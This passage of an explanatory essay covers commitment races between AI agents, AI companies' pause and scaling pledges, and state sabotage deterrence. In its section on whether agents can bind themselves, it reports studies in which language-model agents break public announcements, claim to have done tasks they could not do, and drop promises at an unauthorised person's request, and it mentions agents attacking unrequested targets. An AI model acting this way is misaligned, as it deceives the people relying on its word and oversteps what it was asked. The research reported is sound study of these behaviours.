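| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Committing early doesn't help the demander, so there is no reason to race. This protection leaves the responder with $3.33 instead of the $4 he would get by simply accepting the $6 demand.

Kokotajlo agrees that a rational agent would do something like this, but he worries that the AIs people actually build may not. Standard theories of rational choice tell an agent to make the best reply to whatever it faces, and an AI might pick up that habit early and get caught in a race before it learns a better one. He has since said he expects AIs to handle these situations at least as well as human societies do, though he still treats the problem as a priority.

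Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, has raised a harder problem. Refusing unfair demands deters only those who anticipate the refusal and adjust to it. A rival may already have committed, for the same reason you did, to demand a large share and never compromise. If you refuse, it will not profit from you, but both of you will suffer. The rival may also sincerely believe that $6 is the fair share and punish you for insisting on $5.

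The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. A man on a desert island is enslaved by someone who threatens to blow them both up. The man frees himself by visibly becoming a person who ignores all threats. Then his former master forgets this and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The man ignores it, and the master kills them both. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if acting on it in a case like this is irrational.

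Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto (2024) disputes Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligent agents will surely find a way to coordinate. Soto argues that updateless agents may do worse in complex environments because they rely on their early beliefs, get stuck with them, and miscoordinate with others. The race gives them a reason not to think further about each other, so they might never apply their intelligence to the problem. This seems to be a sound objection to the claim that coordination is certain, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. That depends on what beliefs the AIs start with, which nobody knows.

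The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents have no real need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can put off looking for as long as it likes. The post recommends that each agent choose a moderate demand and a graduated punishment, so that a small overlap between their demands does only limited damage.

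In the post's example, both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. The final share *x* satisfies *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so each side keeps 47%. But the method depends heavily on good guesses. If both demanded 60% under the same rule, each would keep only 20%, and if both demanded two-thirds, they would destroy the whole pie.

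Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A careful agent could add an exception and yield to any rival that had committed itself without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some fights without encouraging exploitation, since the exception excludes anyone who knows about it. But if careful agents reason this way, an agent that commits without thinking wins, which restores the incentive to commit first. The author still thought graduated punishment might keep a small clash from becoming a disaster.

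### Delays and softer collisions

Other proposals accept that agents will try to commit and aim to reduce the damage. A protocol called Boomerang, for example, would require a delay before any commitment takes effect. Suppose Alice commits to driving straight in a game of Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her move. Neither commitment binds for a minute. During that time each submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw, and only Bob, who came second, may make his depend on hers. He can therefore avoid a crash by submitting "withdraw if Alice confirms". The decisions have to be sealed to prevent a new race to confirm first.

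This protocol deals well with letters that cross in the post, but Bob can still confirm in the hope that Alice will lose her nerve. It also needs some institution to record the order of commitments. Agents must find it harder to commit outside the protocol, because a party that already has a quicker way to commit has little reason to join.

Another approach leaves the bargaining as it is and makes failure less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) call a change to how agents bargain a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose that in the 80–20 example the parties arrange for a clash to leave them with 10 each instead of nothing. If they still commit 60% of the time, each expects 35.6 instead of 32.

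If they respond to the softer penalty, however, the equilibrium probability of committing rises to 0.75. They then clash 56% of the time, and each expects a payoff of only 27.5. So besides making conflict milder, the agents have to bargain exactly as if it were still as bad as before.

Surrogate goals are one way to do this. An AI adopts an extra goal that matters little to its owner, and responds to threats against that goal just as it would to threats against what the owner really values. Threateners can then target the surrogate, and if they carry out the threat, the owner loses much less. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

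DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such arrangements have the advantage that nobody loses bargaining power and the parties need not agree on what is fair, so they would help even the two AIs with different fairness standards. But he warns that AIs, or the people directing them, might first lock in commitments that rule these arrangements out or weaken the other side's reasons to accept them. Finding an arrangement may also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) found efficient methods for deciding whether one exists in some cases, but showed that other cases are computationally hard.

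Practical work has barely started. In February 2026, the group held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make these arrangements more likely. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of plainly bad behaviour in models. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how he plans to build such tests.

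### Can AI agents bind themselves?

Kokotajlo's second premise is that AIs will find it easy to make commitments that others believe. Current language models provide some evidence on the simpler question of whether they do what they said they would.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six games. The games included splitting a restaurant bill equally, fishing in a shared lake and deciding whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it is fairly empty. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action in private. The announcements were not binding. In groups made up of a single model, how often agents broke their word depended greatly on the game:

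| Model | A low rate | A high rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (reward set by the least effort anyone makes) | 96.7% (splitting the bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (reward set by the least effort anyone makes) | 61.9% (one player must volunteer or all lose) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared lake) | 98.6% (crowded bar) |

In the settings where agents broke their word most often, their private plans had already described the deviation in over 90% of cases. Some behaviour changed with experience. When Claude agents split a bill, all of them went against what they had announced in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then settled between 12% and 28%.

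Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the group. Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. But Llama agents also tended to trust what others announced, which hurt them in groups with other models. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted.

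These rates come from artificial games, and the researchers caution against reading them as estimates for deployed systems. They also don't test whether an AI could bind itself through its code. They do show that a model's announcement is, by itself, poor evidence of what it will do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of nine models in one-round games, found that models deviated from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios, and that most models usually gave no sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the experimenters in that study had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to promise anything.

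Adding a commitment device can make matters worse. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models high-stakes scenarios based on standard games, then let them exchange messages or sign binding contracts. Both options slightly improved results across all the games. In Chicken, however, models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. A trusted mediator who privately advised each side produced the largest improvement overall. The devices existed only as text in the prompt, so the experiment tests how models reason about commitments, and they reasoned much as Kokotajlo feared.

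A promise also binds very little if anyone can cancel it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) had an assistant in a team chat promise one person that it would do something, such as book a room. When a colleague with no authority over the promise told it not to bother, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the task in 83% of runs. Some promises are impossible to keep from the start. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots without tools for things like a reminder the next day. Four small open models promised something they could not do, or claimed to have done it already, in 45.9% of replies, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

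Some of this is easy to improve from outside the model. Wei and colleagues gave the assistants a short written policy on who may release a promise, and had them keep a ledger of what they had promised and to whom. The smaller GPT-6 Luna responded correctly in 49% of cases with the policy alone, and in 83% with both the policy and the ledger. If AI agents become able to make commitments that others can rely on, they may well do so more through records, contracts and code that other parties can inspect than through the model's statements about itself.

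## Promises and threats in the competition to build AI

Companies and states competing over AI often announce what they will do if a model becomes dangerous or a rival slows down. How firmly such a statement binds them depends on exactly what they have committed to, who can release them, whether anyone would see a breach, and what they would lose by it. The main weakness of the house buyer's bet was that the seller could pay the third party to cancel it. Many pledges about AI are even easier to escape, because the company or state that made them can cancel them alone.

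### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

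Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

Its main reason is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

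Anthropic's announcement of the change (2026) also described practical difficulties. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

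Schelling's theory gives the main argument some support. In the spy table, an unconditional commitment to leniency didn't change what the spy did. Similarly, a company that will pause regardless of what its rivals do gives them no new reason to pause. But the old pledge may have influenced rivals in another way. Anthropic says the pledge encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months.

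Critics reply that a pledge doesn't bind anyone if its author can rewrite it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Outsiders cannot veto changes to the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic does not have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

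A pledge that can be rewritten still binds whoever made it, to the extent that rewriting it would hurt them. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. But the company dropped the pledge before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have required large sacrifices. A rival or government deciding whether to rely on such a pledge would care most about those levels.

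### What Anthropic and OpenAI will do about competitors

Anthropic retains some commitments that depend on its rivals. They appear in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

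| Situation | What Anthropic has committed itself to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
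| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race in which some rival is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, though it is not in the appendix. It may also be the most likely case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

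The second row resembles a promise, because Anthropic would be rewarding its rivals' caution with its own. If every company adopted the same clause, the industry could settle into a state where all the companies are careful, or one where none are because the others' carelessness releases each from its commitment. The clause would help to preserve the first state but would not get the companies out of the second.

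OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out safeguards and specifies when the company may relax them. If a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

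As written, OpenAI's policy is firmer than Anthropic's appendix on a close race with a careless rival, because OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless it meets these conditions. OpenAI would also break the policy if it relaxed them in secret. But each company judges for itself what its rivals have done, and each can rewrite its own policy.

### Would anyone see a breach?

Events in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a commitment applies. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the automation threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The safety document for its newest model, dated the previous day, said that this model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that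 both can be true, because the safety document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But the clauses about rivals depend on whether a highly capable model exists or is imminent, and an outsider cannot easily tell that from the two statements.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. In July, it specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate was constant or slowing. There is a good argument for this, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the new wording gives both Anthropic and its critics room for interpretation, much as the Formosa Resolution did over Quemoy.

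METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has examined Anthropic with unusual access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot judge the missing evidence for themselves.

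Procedural commitments are easier to check. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can see whether it does. It must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the unredacted version.

The policy contains no penalty for a breach. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as California's SB 53, a law on AI safety disclosures, in separate documents. Breaking the policy would therefore mainly harm the company's reputation with its staff, its customers and the public.

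### The calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Publicly agreeing with an essay is easy and doesn't commit anyone to a particular speed.

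Amodei's plan has three steps, each depending on different people:

- **Outside evaluators inside the companies.** Anthropic committed itself to this alone. The evaluators would have access like that of employees, and could check whether the company kept its other commitments.
- **Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.** This requires other companies in democratic countries to take part. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult, so it also requires help from governments.
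- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** This requires agreement between states and some way to verify compliance.

The first step matters most for credibility, because a limit on speed means little if nobody can check it. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one.

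Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that he calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. The waits would add up to only 84 days over the six generations of models he assumes for the sake of argument.

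Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment. The delay is better evidence of restraint than a statement would be, because the company loses time against its rivals. Its overall loss is less clear, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but if investors reward delays, a company that only wants to look careful also has a reason to announce one.

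### Which kind of pause is easier to get?

In June, Anthropic said it would support a full pause only if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company thought a lone pause would be easier to enact but would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

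In November, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against SURA*, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed over a closely related question. They disputed whether "we will pause if others do" is easier to obtain from a company than a pause that ends if nobody follows. A made-up example shows what the answer depends on. Two companies have 24 months of competition ahead of them, with these monthly payoffs:

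| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A company that says "I'll pause if you do" gives up nothing if its rival keeps racing. The statement is therefore easy to obtain but uninformative, because a company that never expects to have to pause can say it too. If both companies say it, both may keep racing while each waits for the other to pause.

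A company that instead pauses alone for three months gives up 2 a month, or 6 in all. If the rival then joins, the company gains 2 a month for the remaining 21 months, or 42. The pause is worth trying if the chance that the rival joins is above 6/42, or about 14%. But if a failed pause also causes a lasting loss of position worth 30, the chance has to be above 50%.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 a month instead of 3, so each company is tempted to keep racing while the other pauses. The rival gets 57 over the two years if it never joins, 96 if it joins at once and 99 if it joins on the last day. The deadline can still work, but it gives the rival a reason to wait. Once both have paused, each gains by secretly starting again, so they need inspections.

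The conditional statement is easier to obtain, but an actual pause may not be. A company can begin a trial pause by itself, but a conditional pause that others could rely on requires agreement on who has to stop, what counts as stopping and who checks. It may also require permission under competition law. The trial looks better when a company can tolerate a delay of a few months and its rivals are likely to respond. Anthropic's six-week delay is only a partial test, since its length depends on the company's own safety work and not on whether anyone follows.

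The companies don't sort their statements into promises and assurances, so the following classification is an interpretation:

| Statement | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pledge to pause | Commitment, weakly binding | It didn't depend on rivals, but the company could rewrite it |
| Anthropic will match rivals that all have strong safeguards | Promise, weakly binding | It might be tempted to move ahead, and it judges the evidence itself |
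| OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has none | Closest to a warning | It tells rivals how OpenAI may respond, without obliging it to |
| Anthropic would support a pause if others stopped too | Assurance at most | It holds only if Anthropic still prefers a joint pause when the time comes |
| Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely | Assurance | It describes what the company expects to want |
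| Anthropic will host outside evaluators | Commitment | It doesn't depend on rivals, and ending it would be visible |
| The 14-day wait, and other companies' support for slowing down | Binds no one | The first is an experiment and the second an opinion |

The fourth row has become more doubtful since June. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. That doesn't formally contradict support for a pause that includes those states, but it gives rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to join such a pause.

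### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States can threaten each other more directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under it, no state bids for dominance through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

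The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would begin with espionage, then interfere covertly, for example by using hackers or insiders to degrade a training run. It might then launch open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. The early steps are easier to believe than the later ones, as with a donor's small cuts in aid. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the major AI powers already face the prospect of such sabotage. A state that says it would sabotage a rival is giving a warning if it would rather do so than be dominated, and making a threat if it would shrink from the risk of war.

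One objection is that a state may not be able to observe a rival's progress. Suppose a state gains 10 if its bid for dominance succeeds, loses 5 if the bid is sabotaged, and gets 0 if it holds back. It will then be deterred only if the chance of being stopped is above two-thirds. If its rival detects 70% of such projects and sabotage works 80% of the time, that chance is only 56%. Schelling's target could be deterred by a risk of just over 9% because it stood to lose ten times what it could gain. A state that believes AI would bring it lasting dominance may think it has more to gain than to lose.

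The other objection is that states would have to agree, at least roughly, on which projects justify sabotage. Anthropic has found its own threshold for automated research hard to define, and METR remained uncertain about the company's progress even with privileged access. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. A state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

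Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states should distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI and set out the steps of escalation in advance. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on espionage alone. Inspections would help with both objections, but a state has to accept them, and it might well refuse if its rival could also use the inspectors' findings to choose what to attack.

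### Restraint by the state in the lead

A leading state could instead bind itself not to exploit its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026) discusses this approach and two ways to make it believable, costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal is an act that a state bent on domination would be unwilling to take, which could include opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors. In a foreclosure guarantee, the state gives up in advance an option for exploiting its lead, which it could do by handing control of key computing resources to a joint body.

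A rival that expects to be dominated once it falls behind in building AI has strong reasons to race or to sabotage the leader. A believable limit on what the leader will do would weaken both motives. It would also address the weakness that Sechser suspected in strong states' threats, which is that these states cannot believably promise to stop making demands.

Such a limit is difficult to make binding. A later government can reverse a declaration or withdraw from a treaty, and inspectors who visit known data centres may miss a secret one. Physically giving up an option is harder to reverse, but it leaves the state exposed if a third party takes the lead. The United States also might not have long to offer restraint while it is ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

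Current policy combines pressure with cooperation. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes American steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and urges the United States to keep its export controls. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't stop either from racing.
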